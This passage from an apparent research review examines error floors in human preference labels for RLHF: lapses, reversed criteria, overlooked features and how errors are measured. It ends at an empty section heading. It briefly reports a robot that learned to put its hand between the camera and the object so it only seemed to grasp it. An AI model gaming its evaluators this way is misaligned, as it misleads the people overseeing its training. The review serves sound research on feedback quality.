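Jones used more catch trials, about 55 per person, with 35 children and 34 adults who judged which of two images was noisier. The median lapse rate was 1.9% in both groups. Jones defines the lapse rate as twice the error rate, but by that definition a single error in 55 trials would give a lapse rate of 3.6%. The 1.9% therefore looks like the error rate before doubling, which would mean the typical participant made one error.

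Participants in Jones's study sat on a games-console balance board that recorded how much they moved. Children moved more on the catch trials they got wrong, which supports the idea that their concentration had slipped. But the link was too weak to identify individual lapses reliably, and it did not appear in adults.

Adults in other experiments lapse at broadly similar rates. *Perceptual sensitivity supports online control*, a study of walking on a treadmill with two belts, pooled all participants' judgements of which belt was faster and fitted a lapse rate of 4.7%, which implies a floor of about 2.4% on the error rate. These tasks take seconds and involve no reading, so their lapse rates may not hold for people comparing long answers.

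They are also a poor guide to the effects of fatigue. In the study by Manning and colleagues, errors occurred throughout the session, with a hint of an increase at the end of the longest procedure, but annotators may work for hours. Practice could also reduce errors, as it did for the economists' trembles. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that available datasets usually lack information on time on task, breaks and workload, so outsiders cannot check which effect is larger.

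They hypothesize that strain changes what annotators prefer as well as how carefully they answer. If strain pushes many people's judgements the same way, collecting more labels won't average the effect out. They have proposed tests of this hypothesis but have not yet run them. They also concede that most public evidence of strain comes from workers who label harmful content rather than people who rank responses.

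### Lapses as exploration

Errors on easy trials may have a cause other than inattention or clumsiness. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained rats to go to the right-hand port when a series of clicks, flashes or both was fast, and to the left-hand port when it was slow. A correct choice earned a drop of water. Across 17 rats, the lapse rate averaged 21% for clicks alone, 17% for flashes alone and 6% for the two together.

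Clumsy movements should be equally common whatever the rat has just seen or heard, so they cannot explain the difference in lapse rates. Inattention might explain it, if two signals hold a rat's attention better than one. To test this, the researchers paired the clicks with flashes at a rate close to the boundary between fast and slow, which gave the rats almost no help. These trials held the rats' attention as well as the helpful ones did, yet the rats lapsed more on them.

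The researchers then changed how much water rats earned for a correct choice at the right port. Rats lapsed less on fast trials when the reward was larger and more when it was smaller, but their lapse rate on slow trials did not change. If inattention caused the lapses, the rate should have changed on both kinds of trial, because a rat that ignored the signal could not have known which kind it was on.

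Pisupati and colleagues conclude that the rats were exploring: they sometimes tried the option that seemed worse, in case it paid off. In simplified form, the chance of choosing the better port is

σ(k·r),

where r is the difference in expected reward between the ports, and k grows as the rat becomes surer of what each port pays. However obvious the signal, r cannot exceed one drop of water, so accuracy levels off below 100%. If k·r peaks at 3, for example, the floor is 4.7%. With a drop half as large again, the peak is 4.5 and the floor 1.1%. An error floor can thus arise from a logistic rule like Bradley-Terry's if the gap that drives the choice has a ceiling.

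On some trials a light marked the port with the water, so the rats didn't have to work out which one to choose. They chose the wrong port on about 1% of these trials or fewer, and changing the rewards did not affect this rate. Pure movement errors seem to be rare, at least in rats.

The case for exploration is good but is based on few animals, with three rats in each test of reward size. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that mice in similar tasks switched between several performance states, so a single lapse rate may average over periods of good and bad performance.

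Exploration is a less likely cause of annotators' errors. The rats had to learn the rule from drops of water, but annotators have written instructions and often never find out whether a particular label was right, so deliberately choosing the worse response would teach them little. The ceiling on reward may still apply to annotators. An annotator who earns a fixed fee per label gains no more from getting a clear pair right than a close one, so a wide gap gives them no extra reason to click carefully.

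### A few careless annotators

Suppose that 90% of annotators lapse on 1% of pairs, that the other 10% click at random all day, and that everyone labels the same number of pairs. The average lapse rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%,

and the error floor is half of that, 5.45%. The random clickers account for about 92% of the lapses. Without them, the floor would be 0.5%. If all the annotators lapsed on 10.9% of pairs instead, the floor would be the same, but removing any of them would not lower it.

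In small teams, the error floor depends heavily on who happens to be hired. If one in ten annotators in the hiring pool clicks at random, about 35% of ten-person teams will have no random clickers, and their floor will be 0.5%. A team with two will have a floor of 10.4%.

In the catch trials of Manning and colleagues, about half the participants made no errors while some children made several, which may reflect this kind of concentration. Luck could explain part of that pattern, because if everyone had a 1.4% chance of error on each of the 48 trials, about half would still have made none. The steady fall in errors with age is better evidence that people differ, though a paid workforce would not vary in the same way.

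In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently from two datasets of human feedback on AI. Removing them flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A minority of random clickers would pull mean ratings towards the middle of the scale, but they would seldom overturn a clear majority, because their votes would fall on both sides. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency leaned in one direction, so at least some of these annotators were probably not clicking at random.

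## Misunderstood instructions, criteria and content

An annotator who misunderstands the task answers a different question from the one the developer intended. For example, someone who thinks the task is to pick the more cautious answer will reliably pick it, and paying closer attention will only make their errors more consistent.

The Bradley-Terry model can describe such an annotator if it uses the reward they actually apply. Let r be the reward the developer intends and r′ the reward the annotator goes by. The annotator then prefers item A to item B with probability

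P(A over B) = σ(β(r′(A) − r′(B))).

This person errs mostly on close pairs when measured by r′, which matches the model's assumption, but when measured by r they can err badly on any pair that the two rewards rank differently. The gap Δ is a difference in r, so its effect on the error rate depends on how r′ differs from r. For simplicity, β = 1 here.

### A reversed criterion

If the annotator has the criterion backwards, r′ = −r and the error rate is σ(Δ). This rate is 88% at a gap of 2 and approaches 100% as the gap grows, as it does for the annotator who thought the arrow keys worked in reverse.

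*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug at OpenAI that flipped the sign of the reward while the researchers slept. The researchers had told annotators to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only such text. The annotators had made no mistake, but the case shows that when ratings are reversed, the clearest judgements do the most harm.

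Annotators could have reversed their labels by mistake in Anthropic's harmlessness data, because they had to choose the more harmful response. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gives two reasons for this instruction. Seeing two responses per turn gave workers twice as many chances to catch harmful behaviour, and their choices supplied labelled pairs for training. The researchers then trained a reward model to give the more harmful response the lower score. A worker who kept choosing the less harmful response out of habit would have mislabelled pairs most consistently when the difference in harm was clearest.

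Direct evidence that the question confused anyone is hard to find, and widespread confusion is unlikely. The question suited the job, since workers were trying to make the assistant misbehave. After each conversation, workers also rated from 0 to 4 how well they had succeeded, and conversations with higher ratings tended to get lower scores from the harmlessness model. If most workers had reversed their comparisons, higher ratings should have gone with higher scores, but a few workers doing so would barely have changed the pattern.

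Bai and colleagues did recommend that other developers mainly ask for the more beneficial response, but for a different reason. They believed that steering one set of conversations towards harm and the other towards help had made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

### When only some annotators are reversed

If a share m of annotators apply the criterion backwards and the rest understand it, the pooled error rate is the same as for a flip rate of m, and it approaches m as the gap grows. Asking the same annotators again can distinguish misunderstanding from random flips, which is impossible with one label per pair. The table gives error rates for a gap so wide that a careful judgement is practically never wrong, assuming that slips are independent.

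| How the developer labels each pair | Everyone slips on 20% of answers | 20% of annotators are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of three answers from one person | 10.4% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Majority of eleven people | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Asking the same person the question again does not correct a reversal. On these wide pairs, a reversed annotator gives the same answer almost every time, while one who slips on 20% of answers repeats their answer only 68% of the time. A developer who screened annotators by consistency would therefore keep the reversed annotator over the more accurate one.

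Taking a majority vote reduces error as long as fewer than half of the annotators have misunderstood the instruction in a way that reverses their labels. If 60% have, the majority of three annotators is wrong 65% of the time, and adding more annotators raises the error rate. An ambiguous instruction could easily cause this, since everyone reads the same sentence.

The effect of reversed annotators depends on their share of the labels, which can differ greatly from their share of the workforce. When Bai and colleagues first reviewed their workforce, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. One reversed worker in that group would have reversed about 4% of all labels on clear pairs, and where each pair has a single label, no other annotator can outvote that worker.

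### A feature the annotator overlooks

Most misreadings are less drastic than a reversal. Suppose that an answer's quality is its accuracy plus its style, and that an annotator notices only style. Answer A scores 5 for accuracy and 1 for style, and answer B scores 0 for accuracy and 3 for style. A is better by 3 points overall, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts an error rate of 4.7%. But B leads by 2 points on style, so this annotator picks B 88% of the time.

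Doubling A's accuracy widens the gap to 8 and makes no difference to this annotator. The table compares these pairs with two others.

| A (accuracy, style) | B (accuracy, style) | Gap Δ | Error rate if the annotator sees both | Error rate if they see only style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | 0, 3 | 3 | 4.7% | 88% |
| 10, 1 | 0, 3 | 8 | 0.03% | 88% |
| 5, 3 | 0, 1 | 7 | 0.09% | 12% |
| 1, 5 | 4, 1 | 1 | 27% | 1.8% |

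In the last row, the annotator who sees only style does better than the one who sees everything, because style happens to favour the better answer. The style-only annotator's error rate depends on whether accuracy and style conflict, and on how much the styles differ, so it makes little sense to quote a single error floor for them. Their error rate would be very low on a dataset in which accurate answers are also much better written, and very high on one in which accuracy and style usually conflict.

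Taking a majority makes this worse. Three people who judge by style alone will choose B by majority 96% of the time.

Giving a feature too little weight is less serious than missing it. If an annotator gives accuracy half its proper weight, A's lead of 5 shrinks to 2.5, which still beats B's lead of 2 on style. The error rate on the first pair is 38%, and it falls to 4.7% when A's accuracy lead doubles. A wide enough gap in accuracy outweighs style for this annotator, but never for one who misses accuracy entirely.

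### Summaries that copied the text

OpenAI's early work on summarisation is a well-known case of annotators and researchers wanting different things. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers gave contractors written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. The contractors then picked the best of four summaries, and the researchers trained a model on their choices.

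The model learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Contractors favored copying too, preferring the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary on 97% of the Reddit posts and 89% of the news articles. The researchers concluded that the contractors had evaluated something other than the quality the model was meant to learn.

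The researchers suspected that some contractors looked mainly for copying, because it is quick to check. Copying is a good sign of accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model was accurate on 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But a copied sentence can be accurate and still miss the point of the text. The researchers also acknowledged that they had told contractors to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but had never mentioned copying, so the contractors may have followed the instructions exactly.

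Some of the mismatch may have come from poor human-written summaries of news articles rather than from contractors' mistakes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's follow-up, annotators again preferred the articles' opening sentences to the human-written summaries. This time the researchers checked the result by hand and generally agreed with the annotators.

Misunderstanding is a more plausible explanation for the Reddit posts. The earlier contractors chose simple copying almost every time, but it did badly in the follow-up. The new annotators had detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback, which could explain the change. However, the researchers also filtered the posts and switched to collecting labels in large batches, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instructions.

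### Misreading the scale

Annotators can understand the criterion and still misread the answer scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, recruited 60 crowdworkers to compare image generators. One generator received ordinary prompts, such as "ball on a chair", and the other the same words in scrambled order. For each of four comparisons, the crowdworkers stated the percentage chance that X was better than Y, then the chance that Y was better than X.

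The two numbers should add up to 100%. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky excluded anyone whose numbers totaled more than 110% on even one comparison. This and other exclusions left only 29 of the 60 people.

Not all 31 people necessarily misunderstood probability. The researchers also removed non-native English speakers and people who submitted the task more than once, and those rules had excluded 10% of annotators in a companion experiment. At that rate, about 25 of the remaining 54 people failed the probability check. One contradiction was enough to fail, so they may not have misread the scale throughout. About as many would have failed if everyone had an independent 14% chance of contradicting themselves on each comparison.

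The excluded annotators were more willing to say that one system was probably better than that the other was probably worse, although the two statements mean the same thing. Perhaps some of them treated the percentage as a mark for whichever system the question named first. But the filter catches only totals that are too high, so random errors would also have produced much of this pattern. The measured preference correctly favored the unscrambled prompts with or without these annotators, but it was stronger without them.

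Ratings from 1 to 5 can also introduce errors through rounding. Suppose an annotator rounds every impression up to the next whole number. One system always writes stories worth 3.0 to this annotator. Half of another system's stories are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1, for an average of 2.6. After rounding, the first system gets an average rating of 3 and the second gets 3.5, so the worse system ranks higher. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding can reverse a preference, but only if the two averages before rounding are within a point of each other. A wide enough gap therefore eliminates this error, unlike the error caused by a reversed criterion.

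In a separate test, 90 people judged stories by four versions of the language model GPT-3 and by human writers. Stated probabilities matched all five results that the researchers expected from earlier work, while ratings matched two. The ratings may have done worse partly because people rated only one story per writer but read five before stating a probability.

### Assertive but wrong

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives good experimental evidence that annotators overlook accuracy. The researchers had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some outputs authoritative and others cautious. Crowdworkers marked whether each output contained factual errors, among other faults. The researchers also marked 300 outputs for each type of fault as a reference.

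Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, especially in assertive outputs. They also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found the opposite. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, which left less room for false claims.

These people were probably not careless. In a companion experiment with a similar set-up, the researchers sometimes slipped in an output that the model had written for a different request, and crowdworkers rated it below the other output more than 97% of the time. But an answer about the wrong subject is easy to spot, whereas a false claim in fluent prose takes effort to check. An annotator can therefore pass every such attention check and still miss false claims.

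One possible remedy is to ask about each criterion separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a proposal to give annotators several written rules and collect a preference for each. But crowdworkers also marked the misplaced outputs as less factual, although the truth of a claim does not depend on what the user asked. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form an early impression of an answer and let it affect their other judgements. If so, the separate judgements will share some of the same error.

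These results have limitations. The researchers had proposed the hypothesis themselves, and they concede that their reference labels are not strictly unbiased. The 0.68 correlation between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality doesn't by itself show that tone misled anyone, because better answers may be more assertive. Factual errors did lower crowdworkers' overall ratings, though much less than refusals to answer did, so most crowdworkers are probably closer to the annotator who counts accuracy at half its value than to the one who never notices it.

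### What a clip leaves out

A video clip can hide a feature completely. In its 2017 announcement of work by Christiano and colleagues, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. From that angle, a hand that misses by a little can look the same as one that misses by a lot, so a wider gap in quality would not help the annotator. Adding annotators would not help either, because they would all be watching from the same angle.

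Clips also leave out what happens next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. An annotator who overestimates the car's skill will prefer the cliff road, and may teach a clumsy car to take it. Here r′ is the value of each clip given the abilities the annotator imagines, and r is its value given the abilities the car will have after training.

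To test whether such beliefs affect people's choices, they showed some participants a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the rules and overtook safely. Others saw a car that drifted across lanes and crashed, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with one faster drive and one more cautious drive, all of them legal. Of the 259 participants, 46 per group remained after exclusions and balancing.

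People who had seen the crash leaned further towards caution than people who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was small. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would lean further towards caution than one from the good-driver group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

The analysis used only answers that participants reported giving with extreme confidence, so at least in this experiment, the video influenced people even when they were sure of their answers. It is less clear that the video worked by changing beliefs about the car. Watching a crash could also make someone care more about crashes, which would be a change in values. Participants who saw the crash described the car as less safe, but they would have done so whether their beliefs or their values had changed.

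Dandekar and colleagues also simulated annotators who judged an agent crossing a grid with two cliff squares. The agent made some of its moves at random, and the annotators held different beliefs about how often. The agent usually did best when their belief was correct. When 30% of its moves were random, for example, it earned an average of −3.70 with annotators who knew this and −4.07 with annotators who assumed it never moved at random. But when 10% were random, it did better with annotators who assumed it never moved at random, earning 3.11 rather than the 1.47 it earned with annotators who knew the true rate.

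### Different readings of "helpful"

Annotators can interpret even a short instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Suppose a user writes that they have just failed their driving test for the third time. One response explains how to book another test and the other offers comfort. Annotators who interpret "helpful" differently will choose different responses, and each would probably make the same choice if shown the pair again a month later.

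Psychologists who design tests use the term "measurement non-invariance" when one question measures different things in different people. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that consistency checks cannot detect this problem, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" never contradicts themselves.

Catch trials are better than repeated questions at finding an annotator who has the instructions completely reversed, because that annotator will fail nearly all of them. But someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass, since a good answer is better than gibberish on either reading. To detect this kind of misunderstanding, a developer needs to include pairs where the two readings favour different answers, or ask annotators what they think the word means. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviews and a statistical method called differential item functioning analysis,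 which looks for questions that two groups answer differently even though their overall positions are similar.

The claim that annotators read "helpful" differently rests on examples and decades of survey research, which make it plausible but don't establish how many annotators do so. The claim is part of a broader classification of what may explain an annotator's response.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment |
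|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A fault in the question or in how the person carried out the task | Fix the question or screen annotators |
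| Genuine preference | A real value or taste | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues applied this scheme to 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100.

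The four artifacts are weak evidence of how common misunderstandings are. The sample includes only contradictions, and an annotator who misreads something the same way every time never produces one. The classification also depends partly on the researchers' view of whether the content could support a preference, so their finding that every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude is nearly true by definition.

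### Where error ends and difference begins

Some of these different readings are legitimate. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* deliberately left "harmful" undefined, on the grounds that the concept is complex and subjective. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions about helpfulness, hoping that varied data would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

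The distinction between a misunderstanding and a preference depends on what the developer specified in advance. An annotator who favours comforting responses has misread the guidelines if they define "helpful" as informative, but has expressed a preference if they leave the word open. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalising the model may be appropriate when people's values differ, but that the developer should fix the question when people have understood it differently.

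One way to tell misunderstanding from disagreement is to explain the intended question, or point out the fact the annotator missed, and ask again. Someone who misunderstood should change their answer, and someone who disagrees should keep it. By this test, a red-team worker who answered in reverse and a reader who missed a false claim both made errors. The contractors who rewarded copied summaries are harder to fault, because nobody had told them not to. With the driving clips, whether a choice is an error depends on the annotator's reason. Someone who prefers the slower drive because they wrongly think the car is clumsy has made an error, but someone who prefers it because they dislike risk has not.

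The test can fail, since people may change their answer just to please whoever explains the question. It also leaves some hard cases, such as an annotator who learns that a comforting answer contains a falsehood and still prefers it. Bai and colleagues had told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", so under their instructions this choice would still be an error. If the developer had asked only which answer was more helpful, the choice would be a matter of opinion.

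## What measurements show about errors on clear-cut pairs

Lapses, slips and misunderstandings could all leave an error floor in preference data. Researchers could test for this by sorting pairs by their gap, calculating the error rate at each gap, and checking whether it levels off above zero as the gap grows. But they can only estimate the gap between two pieces of text, and each way of estimating it can hide a real floor or create a false one.

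### Estimating the gap

The cheapest way to identify clear-cut pairs is to ask annotators how much better the preferred response is. Suppose that annotators lapse and answer at random on 6% of comparisons, which makes the true error floor 3%, and that they answer "much better" on 10% of the comparisons they judge carefully. If the lapses are spread evenly across a six-point scale, a third of them fall on the two "much better" points. Out of 100 comparisons, the "much better" group then contains 9.4 careful answers and 2 lapses, one of which favours the wrong response. Even if every careful answer is right, 8.8% of the group is wrong, nearly three times the true floor. If distracted annotators click near the middle of the scale instead, their errors are counted among the pairs rated as close, and the floor seems to disappear.

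"Much better" can also mean different things in different datasets. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues gathered more than 40,000 comparisons for Nvidia through two annotation companies. The most common rating from one company was "better", while ratings from the other were most often at or near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first company trained its annotators to give firmer answers, although the two groups also worked on different prompts. The medium also affects ratings. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people's ratings of two responses were closer together in audio than in text.

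Developers have nonetheless treated the strength of preference that annotators state as a measure of the gap. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta trained Llama 2's reward model to score two responses further apart when the annotator's preference was stronger. Meta dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit diminished with scale.

A trained model's scores are more uniform, but the model makes its own errors. If it ranks 3% of its most widely separated pairs in the wrong order, annotators who never err will appear to have an error floor of 3%. A model can also hide a real floor. If it was trained on labels from people who overlook false claims, it will probably miss those claims too, and its scores will agree with those people's mistakes.

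Another approach is to collect several votes on each pair and treat a lopsided result as a sign of a wide gap. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that votes can split evenly either because the responses are close in value or because the difference between them is hard to see. A fluent answer with a subtle but serious flaw could be far worse than the other response and still get half the votes. A researcher relying on votes would count the resulting errors as errors on a close pair, where errors are expected.

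Games and simulated robots avoid most of these problems because code computes the reward. Researchers have used game scores to estimate how often people mislabel Atari clips, but an overall error rate does not show how errors change with the gap in reward. If two clips had very different rewards only because of something the viewer cannot see, such as torque, annotators would still make errors however carefully they watched.

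All these methods assume that each item has a single score. Xing tested this assumption on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two language models. If each model has a single score, the log odds of A beating C should equal the log odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, departures from this rule made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and it was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Because the votes pool many people and prompts, they don't show that any individual is inconsistent. A single gap per pair therefore seems a reasonable approximation.

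### Errors become rarer as the gap widens

Several recent studies support the basic prediction of distance-dependent noise. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of judging long answers to research questions, compared six AI systems, several of them similar in quality. Agreement between annotators was substantially higher when the researchers looked only at three systems of clearly different quality.

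In the benchmark *ReFigBench* (2026), AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, and both people and an automated judge compare the results. The person and the judge agreed on 72.4% of the 2,990 comparisons in which the person had a preference, and they agreed more often when the judge's scores were further apart. We can learn little from this about how much human error remains even on clear pairs, because a disagreement on such a pair could be the judge's error.

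*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids that problem by comparing people with themselves. After three days, people repeated 68.0% of their choices overall, but the rate depended on how strong the original preference was:

| Original preference | Same side on repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |

Stronger preferences were more consistent, as expected, but the evidence is weak. The difference is about 1.4 times its standard error, and even that figure assumes the 75 answers are independent, though they come from ten people.

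People often failed to repeat a strong preference. If each answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, 73.9% agreement would imply an error rate of about 15%, several times higher than psychologists usually find on catch trials. This figure is not an error floor, because someone who answered "about the same" the second time counted as inconsistent, and some people may have changed their minds. The two responses also came from the same AI model and differed only in its access to personal details, so even when someone strongly preferred one, the choice may have been far from obvious.

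The main dataset, by contrast, probably understates errors on clear pairs, because the researchers discarded 151 of its 972 judgements for incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. People who fail attention checks are the most likely to get obvious comparisons wrong.

In the same project, researchers trained a model to predict strong preferences and tested it on people whose answers it had not learned from. It matched their answers on 72.8% of 291 pairs, on 83.7% of the half where it was most confident, and on 88.8% of the most confident quarter. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', the annotators erred on at most about 11% of that quarter. Accuracy rose again from the half to the quarter, so the figures show no sign of a floor on the error rate, but a quarter of 291 pairs is too few to detect a low one.

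The clearest data on the curve come from a task without text. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the gap was known exactly, from zero to three steps. The answers followed a logistic curve with a slope of 1.14 per step, which implies an error rate of 3.2% at the widest gap. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was widest. This is better evidence than reading speed that people answer clear pairs faster, but it doesn't show that they make more slips when they answer faster.

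### Agreement that a filter guarantees

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether stated preference strength predicts agreement between annotators in the HelpSteer3 data. The researchers hid one annotator's answer for a pair and, when the others all chose the same response, checked whether the hidden answer matched. It matched in 96.35% of cases when the others' preferences were weak, and in all 3,929 cases when they were moderate or strong. Taken at face value, the last result would put any floor on the error rate below 0.1%.

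The perfect score results from how Nvidia prepared the data. Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero, where the sign showed which response they preferred. They then kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points. For example, they would drop a pair whose three ratings were 2, 2 and −1, because the ratings span 3 points. The three ratings for a published pair can therefore disagree about which response is better only if they are 1, 1 and −1, or −1, −1 and 1, which is why every mismatch in the test occurred among the weakest preferences.

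The paper reporting the test cautions that the 100% figures apply only where the other annotators agree. The filter is a more serious limitation, because it removes the answers that would reveal a floor on the error rate. If four people rate a pair 3 and a fifth hits the wrong end of the scale, the filter drops the fifth rating and the pair looks unanimous. The earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024) dataset also kept the three most similar sets of ratings, and it excluded about half of all annotations. This filtering may well be good for training, but measuring errors requires the discarded answers.

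Without such a filter, strong disagreements are common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. On about 39% of pairs, annotators chose different responses and at least one reported more than a slight preference. Differences in taste could explain much of this, so 39% is not an error rate. But it shows that one person's strong preference is poor evidence of a gap everyone can see.

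### Labels that eight reward models contradict

The best-known evidence of errors on clear pairs comes from the Anthropic data. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) scored the responses in that data with eight leading reward models and counted how many models agreed with each human label.

| Models that agreed with the label | Harmlessness data | Helpfulness data | All data |
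|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.02% | 6.78% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.94% | 14.23% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.74% | 36.59% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 22.29% | 42.40% | 37.07% |

They then sampled 40 pairs from each of these four groups and had three people label every pair again. The annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. Where all eight models and the new majority disagreed with the original label, Yeh and colleagues classed 64% of the cases as plain mislabelling. They attributed the rest to causes such as subjective questions, differing criteria and pairs in which both responses were bad.

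Some of the errors are hard to explain as close calls. In one pair, a user asks what to buy their dog for Christmas. The original annotator chose a response that suggests talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs over one that suggests a large dog bed, a throw pillow and toys. In another pair, a user who likes the idea of board games for a date asks what else they could do, and the annotator chose the response that suggests board games again.

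An estimated 3.7% of the dataset is plainly mislabelled, though the sample is so small that anything from 2.7% to 4.8% is plausible. The published percentages fit 33 examined cases, of which 21 were mislabelled. Those 21 are 52.5% of the 40 sampled pairs, and 52.5% of 7.11% is about 3.7%. Multiplying 7.11% by the published 64% gives a higher figure, about 4.6%, because the 64% leaves out pairs on which the new majority did not oppose the original label.

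An error floor is the error rate among clear pairs, so this figure needs a different denominator. If we count a pair as clear when all eight models are unanimous, whether for or against the label, clear pairs make up 44% of the data. If all the mislabelled clear pairs are among those where the models contradict the label, the error rate among clear pairs is about 8.4%.

That would be a high floor, but all eight models can agree on a pair even when one response is only modestly better. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, annotators who never lapse err on 8.3% of pairs with a gap of 2.4. If unanimous pairs are typically about that far apart, noise that depends on the gap accounts for the whole figure. The dog example suggests that at least some errors occur at much wider gaps, but a few striking examples cannot show how many.

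The reward models are also an imperfect standard. In the memory study, a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2, matched users' strong preferences only 58.8% of the time at best, and it would be unreasonable to count the other 41% of those preferences as errors. Yeh and colleagues guarded against this by asking people to check a sample, but three people can share a taste that the original annotator did not. The method also misses some errors, because if the models fail to penalize a false claim that the annotator overlooked, the wrong label ends up in a group that looks reliable.

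Even when a label is certainly wrong, the cause of the error can be unclear. The person who preferred the joke about the dog may have clicked the wrong button, misread the instructions or found it funny. It is also unclear why the two halves of the data differ. On pairs where the models were unanimous, they contradicted 26% of the harmlessness labels but only 14% of the helpfulness labels. The harmlessness workers had to pick the more harmful response, and some may have picked the less harmful one by mistake. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the harmlessness labels were also unreliable because both responses were often bad and annotators, who had no way to say so, had to choose arbitrarily. Their figures come from finished labels, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

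### Telling a floor from a curve that is still falling

Psychophysicists do not treat errors on the easiest items in an experiment as proof that the error rate has a floor, because the rate may still be falling. In the rotated-bars task, the logistic curve predicts 3.2% errors at the widest gap even without lapses, so finding 3% there would not be evidence of a floor. Similarly, the "much better" pairs in the memory study and the unanimous pairs in the Anthropic data are the clearest available, but they may not be clear enough to make an honest misjudgement unlikely.

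Pisupati and colleagues tested whether their rats' choice curves really levelled off or only seemed to because there was too little data at the extremes. They fitted each rat's choices with and without lapses, then compared the fits using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The fit without lapses was worse for 15 of the 17 rats on one measure and for all 17 on the other. The rats completed 347,537 trials in total, which is far more data than most studies of annotators have.

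The researchers also had an independent check, because theory limits how precisely an animal can judge a rate by combining clicks with flashes. When they ignored lapses, the rats seemed to beat this limit. When they let the lapse rate vary between conditions, the rats' performance matched it. Leaving out a real error floor had distorted the estimates of precision. Preference data have no comparable limit to check against.

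Pooling annotators can make errors seem to level off at large gaps even when no annotator lapses. Slopes in the rotated-bars task ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. If neither of the people at the two extremes lapsed, an equal mix of their answers would have an error rate of 22.6% at a gap of 1, the same as a single annotator with β = 1.23. At a gap of 6, that annotator would err 0.06% of the time, but the mix would still have an error rate of 3.1%, because the less precise person finds even these comparisons difficult. A researcher who fitted one curve to the mix would probably estimate a lapse rate above zero, although neither person lapses. Fitting each annotator separately avoids this problem, but it is impossible when a dataset does not record who gave each answer.

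Even a well-measured error floor may vary with incentives. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) assumes that people attend more closely when the reward justifies the effort. In a simulation based on this theory, the fitted error rate at the easy end of the curve fell from about 21% to 0.9% as the incentives grew. If annotators behave similarly, a floor measured at one rate of pay may not hold at another.

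### An experiment that could settle the question

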